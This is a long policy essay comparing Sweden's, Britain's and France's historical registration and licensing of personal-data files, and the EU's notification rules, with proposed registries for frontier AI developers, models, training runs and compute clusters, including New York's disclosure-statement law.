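# What Mandatory Database Registration Teaches About Registries for Frontier AI Models

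## How a registration duty works and what could be registered for AI

A registration duty is a legal obligation to put oneself, or something one owns or does, on a public authority's list. Companies register before they trade, and in many countries laboratories register before they handle dangerous pathogens. From 1973, many countries, especially in Europe, applied this duty to databases of personal data. Organisations that kept computer records about people had to report those records to an authority, and in some countries they had to wait for permission. The European Union dropped its general duty to report these databases in 2018. Legislators and researchers now want similar lists for the most capable AI models, and New York opened a portal for their developers in November 2026.

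### Licences, registrations and notifications

A filing is any document that an organisation must submit to an authority under a registration duty. Filings differ in what the organisation may legally do before the authority answers. A licence is permission that the authority must grant before the activity may start. From July 1973, anyone in Sweden who wanted to keep personal data on a computer needed a licence from a new Data Inspection Board. Under a registration, the organisation must have an entry on an official list and breaks the law if it operates without one, but officials do not decide whether the activity is a good idea. Britain's first data protection law worked this way. Times Higher Education's *When the personal becomes public* explained to academics that it was an offence to hold personal data without an entry, or to use the data for a purpose that the entry left out. Under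 a notification, the organisation only has to tell the authority what it is doing, usually before it starts, and can go ahead without waiting for approval.

Official names don't reliably show which of these a law contains. When Britain replaced its 1984 act in 1998, it renamed the duty "notification", but people kept calling it registration, as the Bar Council's guidance to barristers, *Data Protection* (2017), noted. New York lawmakers call their document a "disclosure statement", but the duty to file it is a registration duty. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the text that takes effect on 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This is not a licence, because the section gives officials no test for rejecting a complete statement.

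These distinctions are also less clear in practice. A licensing office that approves every application is in effect running a register, while a registry whose staff can reject incomplete forms can delay a project for months. Countries can also enforce similar principles in quite different ways. *Regulating Privacy*, Bennett's 1992 comparison of four countries, found that their laws rested on much the same rules for handling data, which Sweden enforced through licences, Britain through a register, Germany through an ombudsman and the United States through lawsuits by citizens.

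### The parts of a regime

The trigger is the condition that makes a filing compulsory, such as a type of data or an amount of computation. It largely determines how many filings arrive, and therefore how much attention each one can get. Swedish lawmakers chose a very broad trigger that covered nearly any computer file about identifiable people, except files for purely personal use. New York's trigger is narrow because it requires a huge amount of computation and also depends on the company's size.

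New York asks a developer for its business names, addresses, main owners and three people to contact. A longer form gives officials more information, but more of it goes out of date, so a regime also needs a rule on updating. New York developers must renew their statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the facts in the statement change materially. In Sweden, an organisation that stopped keeping a licensed file had to tell the Board.

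The office that receives registrations has to read them, and its powers matter as much as its headcount. If it can only check that forms are complete, it learns only what filers choose to disclose. Sweden's inspectors could check more than the forms. According to the Data Inspection Board of Sweden's *The Data Act 1973* (1996), an English translation of the law as it stood from 1989, they had a right to enter premises, see documents and have the computers run for them. Outsiders see only the public register, if there is one. New York's office must publish the names of developers that have filed, without their contact details.

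The last elements of a registration duty are penalties and fees. A Swede who kept a file without a licence risked a fine or up to a year in prison, and the state would normally confiscate the file. New York's civil penalty is $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a statement or leaves false information uncorrected. The Swedish Board charged applicants for the time spent on their cases, at 315 kronor an hour in 1979. New York will divide the cost of running its regime among the large developers, which is feasible only because they are few and rich.

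### Why lawmakers wanted lists of databases

In October 1970 Swedes had to return population and housing census forms. The questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965, but this time there was an uproar in the press. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) reviews the arguments. Critics feared that officials would use the personal number that every resident has to link separate files, so that harmless details added up to an intrusive portrait. They brought up Orwell's *1984*. They also objected to Statistics Sweden, the government's statistical office, selling personal data to companies.

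Many ordinary people may not have shared the alarm. When Statistics Sweden surveyed the public that autumn, 71 per cent thought the census useful and only 13 per cent had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, though the office was asking about its own work. Parliament still passed the Data Act on 12 April 1973, with wide agreement between the parties. Ilshammar describes the act as a compromise. Some critics had wanted to ban computer files on people or abolish the personal number, whereas licensing largely let the files keep growing under the supervision of a public authority. This origin matters when judging such regimes, because a law of this kind can succeed politically by reassuring the public, whether or not anyone reads the forms.

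The deeper worry was secrecy. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, set out five principles, the first of which was that no system of records about people should exist in secret. The report also describes a case from the German state of Hesse, which in 1970 passed the world's first law on automated data processing and appointed a commissioner to oversee the state's own files. The commissioner learned that a university clinic had a computer only when a newspaper reported a fire there. A supervisor who finds out about systems this way has reason to want a list of them.

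A complete list also looked possible, since the computers of the 1960s filled rooms and only large organisations used them (History News Network). Even so, the Swedish Board had received about 20,000 licence applications by 1979 (von Brunken, *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden*, 1979). Britain began registering in 1986. When Britain's registrar later set out to simplify the process, her legal adviser Rosemary Jay explained that the system dated from a time when fewer people used computers and the registry had no experience of registration (Sage, *The Lawyer*).

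The American committee had foreseen the problem when it considered and rejected a federal agency that would register or license every automated system of personal data. Its chapter *Safeguards for Privacy* gives two reasons. First, an enormous number of institutions used such systems, so regulating them all would be complicated and costly. Second, the systems differed in purpose, complexity and setting, and the committee thought that the possible harm came from those features as much as from the computer. It preferred to give people rights that they could enforce in court, with punitive damages. Congress followed with the Privacy Act of 1974, which dealt with the federal government's own files. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report No. 93-1183* lists preventing the secret gathering of information as one aim. Both countries feared secret collection of information, but they disagreed about whether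 a universal list was the remedy.

### From 1973 to 2018

CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge, divides European data protection statutes into three generations: 1973 to 1994, 1995 to 2015, and 2016 onwards. The first generation consists of national laws, beginning with Sweden's. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, issued recommendations in 1973 and 1974 and a binding treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. The treaty set out principles for handling data, and most of the organisation's members based their laws on them (Hustinx, 2014, *EU Data Protection Law*).

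The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 made notification a general duty across the member states. Seipel (1996) wrote in *Comments on the EC Data Protection Directive* that Swedish lawyers were already struggling to apply the idea of a "file", which dated from the early 1970s, to relational databases and worldwide networks, and he saw the same "register thinking" in the new Directive. By 2003 Austria, Finland, Sweden and Britain had jointly proposed changes to several of its articles, including the one on notification, and the Netherlands later joined them. Poullet (2006) reports in *EU data protection policy* that the European Commission preferred not to change the text. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, ended the general duty to notify.

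### Frontier models and the computation behind them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so New York and California use the amount of computation used in training. New York's law, as reproduced by the risk and insurance publisher IRMI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A training run computes a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, from a large body of data.

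Compute, short for computing power, can mean either the total number of operations in a training run or the number of operations per second that a cluster, a large group of linked chips, can perform. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second. Together they perform 10^20 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. If the chips sustain only a third of that speed, the run takes about five weeks.

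The threshold is an imperfect proxy for capability. A developer that uses compute more efficiently can train a strong model below the threshold, and under this trigger it does not have to file.

### Four things a registry could list

The simplest registry lists developers, as New York's will. An official can use an entry to find out who is responsible for a model, who owns the company behind it and whom to call in an emergency. The entry doesn't show how many models the company has, what they can do or whether a bigger one is in training. A major advantage of this design is that entries stay accurate for a long time, because companies change slowly.

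A registry of models would collect more substantive information. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers confidentially describe each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office, without handing over the model itself. The entry on capabilities would be the least reliable, because the paper acknowledges that it remains unclear what such models can do, and an honest entry may be wrong within weeks of release. Developers also revise their models constantly, so someone has to decide which revisions count as new models. Swedish lawyers had much the same trouble defining a "file". And if the duty begins at release, officials won't learn about models that companies use only internally.

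Registering training runs would give officials earlier notice. Before a run began, the developer would report roughly how much compute it planned to use, where and when, and officials would have some weeks to ask about safety tests or prepare their own. They could not learn what the finished model would be able to do, because the developer would not know either. Developers run many small experiments for every large run, so the rule that triggers registration has to pick out the few runs that matter and account for runs that grow after they start.

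Clusters are the hardest of the four to hide because they occupy buildings, draw a great deal of electricity and stay put for years. Officials could use a cluster register to see who is able to train a frontier model and where, but not whether the chips are training a model, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather at a given moment. The owner is often a cloud company that rents the machines out, so the registered name may not be the developer's. The register would be most useful as a check on other filings. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year, thirty times New York's threshold. If nobody using them has registered a run, an inspector has a reason to ask why, though there may be an innocent explanation.

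### What would count as better oversight

Did registering databases help authorities and the public better oversee what organisations did with personal data, or did it mostly produce paperwork? And does the answer apply to a few dozen AI developers, when the old regimes covered hundreds of thousands of organisations?

A register works if someone does something useful because of a filing. The number of entries shows only how many people filed. A register can help officials find problems, as when they read an entry, spot a practice that breaks the law or puts people at risk, and get it changed. It can also help them target inspections, if using it to decide whom to inspect turns up more than following complaints and newspaper stories would. And it can inform people outside the authority, who might look up an entry and then complain, take their business elsewhere or write an article. In each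 case, the benefit should be measured against what everyone would have known without the register. That is a demanding standard for a list of frontier developers, because most of them are already well known.

If none of this happens, registration is only paperwork. The signs are stock phrases in the answers, entries that nobody opens, and staff who spend their time chasing renewals. Fee income is not oversight either. It may well pay for inspectors, but a levy without registration would too.

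Some early figures suggest that informing people is difficult. In European surveys from 2003 that Poullet discusses, 68 per cent of respondents did not know that data protection authorities existed. Only 32 per cent had heard of their right to see and correct data about themselves, and 7 per cent had used the right of access. The surveys did not ask about registers, but people who do not know an authority exists are unlikely to consult its register.

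Hadfield and colleagues argue that a registration duty would also expose the few who avoid it and who may deserve a closer look, since nearly everyone who complies will mean no harm. This works only if the authority has some other way of noticing who is missing, and in Hesse it noticed only because of a fire. The frontier AI field is small, which should make missing developers easier to notice and removes the American committee's objection about quantity. The committee's point about variety still stands, because the danger from a model depends on what it can do and who is using it, and a registry entry may contain little information about either.

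## Licence, register entry or declaration: Sweden, Britain and France

Sweden, Britain and France all made organisations report their computer files on people, and all three later reduced the paperwork. Sweden issued licences and Britain kept a register, while a French company could start using a file as soon as it had a receipt for its declaration.

### Sweden's licences

Licensing is the strictest of these regimes, and the MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply it to AI models. French officials observed licensing in Sweden in 1979, when they visited the Swedish Data Inspection Board twice while setting up their own authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Their account is an annex to CNIL's *Premier rapport au Président de la République et au Parlement* (1980).

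Applicants sent a one-page form with thirteen annexes on matters such as where the data came from, who would receive the results and how the applicant would correct errors. An expert reviewed the papers, often phoning the applicant, and could ask for an inspection before deciding. Questions of principle went to the Board's eleven members, who included four members of parliament, a doctor and representatives of employers and unions.

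In 1974 the Swedish branch of Reader's Digest applied to use a file of Swedish families. The Board refused, because it wanted to stop private population files from multiplying, and asked the government to create a single state file with rules on its use. Once the state file existed, the Board ordered the owners of similar files to destroy them and pointed the company to the official one. The company appealed to the minister of justice, who held that the Data Act did not cover files of this kind. Parliament then amended the act to cover them. When the company applied again, the Board inspected it, had some of its data erased and refused a second time, and the minister rejected the new appeal.

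After most refusals, the applicant came back and accepted the Board's terms. Its conditions could also end a project. A credit card company planned to analyse which restaurants its customers visited, how often and with how many guests. The Board agreed provided that each customer consented every time, and the company dropped the plan.

Such cases were a small part of the Board's workload. Planners had expected about 5,000 computer files by the third year, but there were 15,000. From July 1973 to the end of 1978 the Board dealt with 5,342 ordinary applications from private organisations, 236 from public bodies and 15,214 under a simplified procedure for common types such as customer, staff and tenant files. It had 30 staff besides the director general, 19 of them experts. A simplified application took a quarter of an hour on average, an ordinary one took between one and twenty hours, and the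 police files took a hundred hours. At these rates, the simplified applications took about 3,800 hours over five and a half years, or a little over two years of one person's work. If the ordinary applications averaged five hours, which is a guess, they took about seven times as long in total.

The Board also delegated more decisions to its staff. Its members settled 15 per cent of cases in the first year and 5 per cent in 1978, when section heads settled 60 per cent. Even so, some files from 1974 still had no licence in 1979, and many organisations had never applied because they did not know the law.

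Simplified filings could still help officials recognise a breach. In one case, a landlord's agent refused an elderly person a flat because of information he held. The person complained to the Board and sent the agent a copy. Staff checked the agent's licence papers and saw that he was entitled to keep only a standard tenant file, so he should not have held the information. When they contacted him, he had already put the matter right and signed the lease. But the complaint had led officials to the agent and prompted him to give way.

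In 1982 Sweden stopped examining every file. Each keeper of files now needed one numbered licence, which the Board issued on notification, and had to seek permission only for sensitive files. Although still called a licence, it had become a register entry. The amended act, published by the University of Warwick, also required the keeper to maintain a list of its files, with the purpose of each and the place where it was processed, and to hand over the list on request. This moved most of the record-keeping out of the Board's office, but the Board's caseload kept growing, by 15 per cent a year around 1990 according to a motion in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament.

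The government's bill for a new law, *Personuppgiftslag* (1997), followed the EU directive closely and covered all automated processing of personal data, so the definition of a file mattered much less than before. The law replaced the Data Act in 1998. A later government inquiry, *Datainspektionen* (2002), described the change under the heading "from permits to supervision".

### Britain's register

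The 1984 act put one official, the Data Protection Registrar, in charge of a register of organisations that held personal data on computers. They had six months from 11 November 1985 to apply. Ministers told Parliament that the Registrar was assuming about 300,000 initial applications (Hansard, the official record of debates, 14 November 1985). After four months, about 13,000 had arrived (Hansard, 17 March 1986). The Registrar, Eric Howe, had 44 permanent and 36 temporary staff that May (Hansard, 13 May 1986). If all 300,000 applications had arrived on time, there would have been 3,750 for each member of staff.

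Not everyone filed on time. At the end of 1987 the register held 135,149 entries and the office was still processing about 18,000 applications. According to a minister's statement in Hansard for 13 January 1988, Howe now thought the original estimate was too high and put the shortfall at no more than 100,000. If the shortfall was 100,000, about two in five of the organisations that should have filed had not done so more than a year and a half after the deadline. The office could not tell widespread evasion from a bad forecast because it had no independent list of computer users.

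A few years later Howe asked Parliament to shrink his own register. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported that he wanted to confine registration to sensitive areas, which would cut the number of registrants from 180,000 to around 50,000. He also wanted the act's principles on handling data to bind everyone, registered or not. Under the 1984 act he could serve an enforcement notice only on a registered user. An organisation that failed to register committed an offence, but he could not use his main power to correct its bad practice. An AI registry would repeat this mistake if it imposed safety duties only on registered developers, and not on everyone above the threshold.

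By then Howe had served his first four enforcement notices. Three concerned direct marketing. The fourth went to the Halifax Building Society, a mortgage lender, for failing to answer a request for access to personal data, a breach that no register entry would have shown.

The National Audit Office reviewed the scheme in *Data Protection Controls and Safeguards* (1993). When asked how it would respond, the government said the recommendations were mainly for the Registrar (Hansard for 28 October 1993). Howe could improve how he ran the scheme, but only Parliament could narrow the duty to register, and he had been asking for changes to the act since 1989. Tech Monitor reported that his successor, Elizabeth France, thought it was too late to legislate before the EU directive arrived. So the broad register survived for another two decades. The 1998 act did apply the principles to organisations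 whether or not they had notified, as Howe had wanted.

In 2018 Britain dropped notification but kept the fee. An organisation that processes personal data must pay the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Registrar's successor, unless an exemption applies, and the ICO publishes a list of those who have paid. The ICO's entry *National Data Guardian*, for the official who advises on the use of patients' records in England, is typical of how little the list now contains. It gives a reference number, two dates, a payment tier, an address, a contact for the data protection officer and a statement that the body is a public authority, but no information about the data.

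### France's declarations

Under the French law of January 1978, a government department had to ask CNIL for an opinion and then issue a regulation creating its file, while a private firm only had to declare what it was doing.

CNIL first had to decide what one declaration should cover, and it chose the "application", meaning the files and programs that together serve one main function, such as stock control. It dismissed declaring every operation as absurd, because nobody could file a form each time a clerk consulted a record.

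CNIL wrote simplified standards for common, harmless files. Each standard fixed the permitted purposes and categories of data and, for most kinds of personnel file, the permitted recipients. A firm that stayed within these limits only had to declare that it conformed. CNIL did this partly because it feared a backlog that would paralyse its staff and draw them away from the files that raised real problems. It expected few such files among the 120,000 to 150,000 systems already running.

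CNIL drafted the private-sector payroll standard with associations of computer managers and personnel directors, then consulted the unions and employers. The standard covered pay and staff management because nearly all small and medium-sized firms used one program for both. It left out staff appraisals, which CNIL considered sensitive, so a company that kept them on a computer had to file a supplementary declaration describing how it produced and used the marks. Other companies sent in the short form and went ahead once they had a receipt.

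CNIL received only 520 declarations between January and May 1980, but by the end of June it was receiving about 200 a day, along with some 170 telephone enquiries a day. By 30 September it had registered 11,939 declarations, four in five of which fitted a simplified standard. The total had passed 100,000 by the deadline for existing systems, according to CNIL's *3e rapport annuel 1981-1982*. The share of simplified filings was still nearly 76 per cent in 1994, when there were forty standards (CNIL, *15e rapport annuel 1994*, 1995).

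The declarations let CNIL check how organisations used their files against what they had declared. In the mid-1980s it issued warnings to organisations that had used files for undeclared purposes, according to its *6e rapport annuel 1985*. But it issued few warnings. CNIL's *25e rapport d'activité 2004* (2005) counts 61 since 1978, along with 99 unfavourable opinions and 36 referrals to prosecutors, against more than a million declared files. The comparison slightly overstates the sceptics' case, because CNIL gave opinions mainly on public bodies' files and could not refuse an ordinary private declaration.

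In August 2004, France reformed its system so that the requirements depended mainly on the risk of the processing rather than on whether the body was public or private. Eight categories of processing needed CNIL's authorisation, including genetic data, biometric identity checks, blacklists that could shut people out of a contract and links between files with different purposes. Most other files needed a declaration, and CNIL could exempt common types altogether. Payroll files, which had moved from a declaration to a short form in 1980, now needed no form.

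A firm could also avoid declarations by appointing a data protection correspondent, though files that needed authorisation still required it. The correspondent kept a list of the firm's files, checked that they complied with the law and could take problems to CNIL. The employer could not punish the correspondent for doing the job. The role was modelled on one in Germany, which had required such officers in companies since 1977. By 2004 the German duty applied wherever more than four people regularly handled personal data by computer.

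### Did the forms crowd out inspection?

A common explanation for weak enforcement is that processing forms left officials no time for inspections. Poullet describes data protection authorities as prone to excessive legalism and procedure when they should have been active. He cites the criticisms of David Flaherty, a Canadian scholar whose *Protecting Privacy in Surveillance Societies* (1989) compared five countries, including Sweden and France. Francis Delattre, a member of both CNIL and the French parliament, defended the 2004 reform on similar grounds, arguing that CNIL would spend more time in the field explaining, advising and inspecting once it was free of purely bureaucratic tasks.

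Some direct evidence supports this. The French visitors to Stockholm reported that the Board had to step up inspections from 1977, partly because complaints had risen and partly because it had neglected inspections early on for lack of time and resources. CNIL admitted in 2004 that inspections had played a minor part in its work for 25 years. But the figures, when compared, do not fit a simple trade-off.

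| Authority and period | Filings handled | Inspections | Filings per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1973–78 | 20,792 | 489 | 43 |
| France, 1978–2004 | over 1 million | just over 300 | about 3,000 |
| France, 2004 alone | 70,294 | 45 | 1,562 |
| France, 2015 | 96,323 | 510 | 189 |

The Swedish Board had 30 staff and a far more laborious regime than CNIL's, yet it carried out more inspections in its first five and a half years than CNIL did in its first 25. Some arose from filings, since a licensing expert could ask for a visit while examining an application, or later to check that the keeper was respecting the licence conditions. Others arose from complaints. The Board accepted 175 complaints in 1979, and 80 of them led to an inspection.

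The French figures also count against the theory. Between 2004 and 2015, filings rose by more than a third and inspections rose elevenfold. Some of the new inspections were lighter work. CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2015* includes 155 online checks and 87 checks of video surveillance in the year's total. Without those, 268 remain, about six times the 2004 figure. The 2004 figure was also reduced by a five-month halt in inspections during the change of law. CNIL's staff had grown over the period, and over half of the 2015 filings were short forms, so the rise in filings overstates the rise in work.

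CNIL's powers and priorities explain more. Before the reform, CNIL could only issue a warning or pass a case to a prosecutor, so an inspection had limited consequences. The new law allowed fines of up to €150,000 for a first breach and €300,000 for a repeat. CNIL's members had also decided in March 2004, before the law passed, that they wanted many more inspections.

Filings seem to have done little to direct these visits. CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2012* lists four prompts for inspections under the data protection law: the agency's annual programme (40 per cent), current events (26), complaints (23) and the follow-up of earlier sanctions (11). Staff may have looked at declarations when they drew up the programme, but the four shares add up to 100 per cent, and none is for inspections prompted by a suspicious declaration.

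Removing paperwork requirements does not automatically lead to inspections. IMY, which succeeded the Data Inspection Board, asked for more money in its budget request for 2023 to 2025, partly because the supervision expected after Sweden abolished its permit requirement for camera surveillance had not happened.

Paperwork therefore does crowd out inspections, but it is only part of the explanation. Forms take time and an office can fall behind on them, but inspectors also need a budget, the power to punish and managers who want inspections. For frontier AI the workload would be modest. Forty filings that each took as long as the Swedish police files would need 4,000 hours, about as long as the Board spent on its 15,000 simplified filings. The registry's staff could read every filing, but whether they inspected anyone would still depend on their budget, powers and managers.

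### Taking stock, and paying for the regulator

Registration also had defenders, and their best argument is in CNIL's first report. Firms took between one and six months to complete the forms, and CNIL considered this time well spent. No single department knew enough to answer, so computer staff, lawyers and managers had to work together. They had to say who was responsible for each system and ask whether they needed a piece of sensitive information and how long to keep it. Signing the form committed the company's management to the answers.

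This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. CNIL was describing its own procedure less than a year after it began, and gave no count of the files that firms had deleted or trimmed. The benefit would also be smaller with a short form that only asks a firm to declare that it conforms, and most filings were short forms from the start. Nor does the benefit depend on sending anything to an authority, since a correspondent who keeps the list inside the company prompts the same questions. By 2015 over 16,000 French organisations had a correspondent, though many shared one, as there were only 4,321.

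The argument about money is stronger. Britain intended from the start to cover the Registrar's costs from registration fees. In Sweden, licences and fees had made the Board self-financing by the late 1980s, and it ended the 1988/89 budget year with a surplus of 1.2 million kronor, according to the same parliamentary motion. But the government still set the Board's spending limit and had offered only 600,000 kronor more, which the motion criticised as far too little for the rising number of cases. Fees therefore give a regulator more staff only if ministers let it spend the money.

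After 2018 Britain treated payment as the main purpose of registration. The first charges ran from £40 a year for the smallest organisations to £2,900 for the largest, so the ICO could collect them without reading descriptions of anyone's databases. Other public bodies help to enforce payment. Under its *Approval standards and guidelines*, the UK Health Security Agency, which shares health data with researchers, accepts an application only if every applicant and data processor has a valid register entry or is exempt. Researchers who want the data therefore have a reason to pay besides the risk of a fine.

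CNIL, which parliament funded by an annual vote, compared staffing across Europe in 2004. Britain had 3.3 data protection employees per million inhabitants and France had 1.3, though the British office also handled freedom of information. Germany had 4.8 and paid for them out of taxes. A fee is thus one way to fund a regulator properly, but a government willing to spend can do so without one.

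## What the forms asked and what authorities did with the answers

By the 1990s, officials in Sweden, Britain and France were collecting different information on their forms and using it differently. The Data Protection Directive (European Union, 1995) set a common minimum for all member states. Articles 18 to 21 covered who had to file, what they had to state, which filings had to be examined in advance and what the public could see.

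### The duty under the Directive

Lawmakers changed the purpose of filings while drafting the law. The European Commission first proposed that organisations should notify only files whose data they might pass on, so that people could find out who held data about them and ask to see it. After the European Parliament's amendments, the aim was to help officials choose whose processing to check. This history comes from the *Working Document* (1997) of the Article 29 Working Party, which brought the national data protection authorities together to advise the Commission. Its papers are the best record of those authorities' views on notification.

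Under Article 18, a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) had to notify the authority before starting any processing that was at least partly automatic. One filing could cover all operations for a single purpose or several related ones, so a company with ten customer databases might need only one form. The article did not make the controller wait for a reply, but member states could be stricter. Britain's "notification" was still a registration, because section 17 of its 1998 act, *Prohibition on processing without registration* (2010), barred controllers from processing personal data without an entry in the register, apart from most paper files and the kinds of processing that ministers exempted.

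Most of Article 18 consists of exemptions. A state could waive or shorten the form for processing that was unlikely to harm anyone, provided it specified the purposes, the data, the people concerned, the recipients and how long controllers could keep the data. This closely resembled CNIL's simplified standards. A state could also exempt controllers that appointed an independent data protection official, like the officers in German companies, to keep an internal list of the processing. Public registers and the membership files of political, religious and trade union bodies could go without a filing too. Exempt controllers still had to obey all the other rules, so the EU avoided the flaw in Britain's 1984 act, which had tied the Registrar's enforcement powers to registration.

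Article 19 required the form to give at least the controller's name and address, the purposes of the processing, the categories of people and data, the recipients, any planned transfers outside the EU and a general description of security. Controllers did not have to say how many people were in a file, where the data came from or how long they would keep the data, unless their own country required it. Oddly, a state that exempted a type of processing had to set a storage period for it, while a controller that filed the full form might never have to state one.

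Article 20 required each state to decide which processing operations carried specific risks and to have them examined before they began, a step called prior checking. The preamble's examples were processing that could exclude people from a right, a benefit or a contract, and some uses of new technology. The authority checked the processing after it received a notification, or the controller's own data protection official checked it and consulted the authority when in doubt. Some national laws then required an authorisation, so the notification served as an application for a licence. The drafters expected very few operations to need prior checking and considered later checks sufficient for the rest.

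Article 21 required a register that anyone could inspect. It contained everything on the minimum form except the security description, presumably because that might help an intruder. For controllers that did not have to file, either the controller or a body appointed by the state had to give the same details to anyone who asked.

### What an inspector could learn from an entry

Marjon's *Data Protection Registry Entry*, a web page from a university in Plymouth, gives an idea of the language filers used. Its examples of what an entry describes include staff, agent and contractor administration; advertising, marketing and public relations; accounts and records; education; student and staff support services; and research. Almost any university could have filed the same words. The table applies the six items in Article 19 to an imagined university, with answers at about the same level of detail.

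| Item on the form | A plausible answer | What an inspector still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The university, at its main address | Which department runs which database |
| Purposes | Education, research, staff administration | What the research projects are |
| People and data | Students, staff and research subjects; education, financial and health details | How many people, and whose health details |
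| Recipients | Suppliers, health services, government | Who receives what, and how often |
| Transfers outside the EU | Worldwide | Which countries, and why |
| Security | Access controls and staff training | Whether they work |

An inspector would learn that the university existed, where to write to it and that it held some health data. That might be enough to put it, like every other university, on a list of places to visit. If a student complained that the university had sold her address to a bank, the inspector could check whether it had filed a suitable purpose, but the university could reply that its filed purpose of "advertising and marketing" covered the sale.

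The Working Party had already seen this problem in 1997. Controllers in Belgium could choose from about 54 preset purposes and those in Britain from 70, or write their own. Controllers liked the lists, and staff found the resulting forms easier to handle. But when the Working Party compared forms from different countries, it found that controllers tended to describe their purposes in very short, often generic terms. It concluded that such descriptions defeated the point of notification, because neither officials nor the public could tell from them whether the processing was lawful. In most member states, officials investigating a controller looked at what it was doing with the data, not at the description it had filed. Some countries with a general duty to notify also found the system very expensive to run, and monitoring based on the filings proved difficult.

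German officials gave the fullest account of reading the entries, in the Article 29 Working Party's *Bericht der Artikel-29-Datenschutzgruppe über die Pflicht zur Meldung bei den nationalen Kontrollstellen* (2005), a report on the duty to notify. Before Germany adapted its law to the directive, public bodies and private firms that handled data for others, such as credit agencies and market researchers, had to file entries describing their data fields in more detail than the directive would have required. About 99 per cent of what they reported was what anyone would have expected of such an organisation. Odd entries were usually typing errors or misunderstandings, and correcting them took more time than seemed worthwhile, because the public almost never looked at the registers. Staff who had used a register once rarely went back, because they had not found what they wanted.

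The German authorities also pointed out that no controller had ever reported doing anything unlawful or even doubtful, since the law did not oblige anyone to incriminate themselves. Staff could not treat a missing entry as evidence that an organisation held no data, because they knew that the registers were incomplete but not whether 10 per cent, 50 per cent or more was missing. When they needed precise, current information, they asked the controller, which had a legal duty to answer, or inspected it on site.

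These officials were not neutral, since they had always disliked keeping the registers and credited the officers inside German companies with much of the country's success in data protection. Still, their complaints are specific and match what the Working Party found in 1997.

A filing can help officials even if it contains no confession, so the point about self-incrimination does not settle the matter. The Swedish landlord's agent admitted nothing in his licence papers, but they set a limit that the Board could hold him to. A filing is useful as evidence if its terms are narrow enough to break. A university could hardly break a promise to use personal data for "education" and "research". Inspectors would find it just as hard to show that a frontier developer had broken the terms of a registration for "general-purpose use", but if the developer had filed a planned amount of compute, a site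 and a start date, they could check those details.

### The case for keeping the form in 2005

The Working Party wrote the 2005 report because the Commission had asked for ways to simplify notification. It relied on a questionnaire that a task force had sent out in January 2004. Despite the German account, the report's main finding was that the overwhelming majority of member states thought well of notifying either the authority or an in-house official. Respondents said that people could use the register as a starting point for complaints, that controllers received a regular reminder of their duties, and that authorities could follow what was happening in their country and plan audits and inspections. The Working Party recommended that any revision of the directive keep notification as a general requirement.

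Authorities in countries that had only recently passed data protection laws had a particular reason to support registration. They saw the form as a way to tell controllers that the law existed. An older authority such as the Swedish one had been telling them so for thirty years, so it gained less from another round of forms. The authorities' views probably depended a good deal on their age, which makes it hard to draw a single conclusion from them.

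Many kinds of processing were already exempt from the general duty, and the Working Party wanted member states to use the exemptions more. In 1997 it estimated that Belgium and the Netherlands had exempted roughly 80 per cent of all data processing. The Dutch list was detailed enough to include rights to burial plots and the transport of pupils to school. Sweden tried to use every exemption that the directive allowed. Its government argued that privacy depended on whether controllers followed the rules when they handled data, not on whether they sent papers to the authority. It also assumed that the controllers who filed were the ones who already followed the rules most strictly. If that was right, officials who used the register to choose whom to inspect would have spent their time on the most careful organisations.

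Many Swedish controllers could skip the filing if they kept the same information themselves, much as keepers of files had done under the amended Data Act. The exemption covered non-sensitive data on their members, employees and customers.

Five countries let controllers avoid notification by appointing a data protection official. At the end of 2003, 5,324 Swedish controllers had appointed 3,133 officials, as one person could serve several organisations. The Netherlands had about 165 officials. A Swedish official who suspected a breach had to report it to the authority if the controller did not correct it as soon as possible, while a German official who disagreed with the board could ask the authority for help. In Luxembourg, controllers could not yet appoint their own employees and had to hire an outsider, such as a lawyer or an auditor.

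The Swedish authority concluded that the officials had raised standards in the organisations they worked for. This conclusion deserves some caution because the authority did not compare these organisations with ones that had no official, and it had spent heavily on training and advising the officials. Controllers who voluntarily appointed an official may also have been more careful to begin with.

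Italy had gone furthest towards a different model. From 1997 to 2003 its authority, the Garante, collected notifications and applications for permission to process sensitive data. It then analysed them to work out which kinds of processing deserved a filing. Under the new law of 2003, a controller had to notify only if its processing was on a list. The list included:

- genetic and biometric data, and data that revealed where people were;
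- certain health data, for example on infertility treatment, mental illness and HIV;
- profiles of people's personalities or buying habits;
- databases on creditworthiness, debts and fraud.

The Garante could add to the list or exempt harmless cases within it. In March 2004 it exempted doctors who handled genetic data only occasionally and did not put the data in a database that others could reach online. Anyone not covered by the list still had to give the same information to anyone who asked.

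Italy's experience is the best evidence in these papers that a general register can be worth having for a while. The filings gave officials an overview of the field, which they used to write a narrower rule. An authority needs such an overview only once, or perhaps every few years. The benefit would be smaller for frontier AI, where officials could get an overview by talking to the few dozen developers.

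### What 25 authorities reported in 2011

In September 2010, while preparing to replace the directive, the Commission asked again how to simplify notification. The Article 29 Working Party replied with its *Advice paper on notification* (2011), which drew on answers from 25 data protection authorities.

Authorities most often used filings to carry out inspections and audits, contact controllers and inform the public. They also used them for prior checking, handling complaints, writing guidance and teaching controllers about the law. Fifteen authorities linked notification to prior checking. Authorities found the purposes and the categories of data most useful, while some considered the description of security the least useful item on the form. Six authorities found all the information useful, and four found none of it useful. If all 25 authorities answered this question, the other fifteen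 found only some of it useful.

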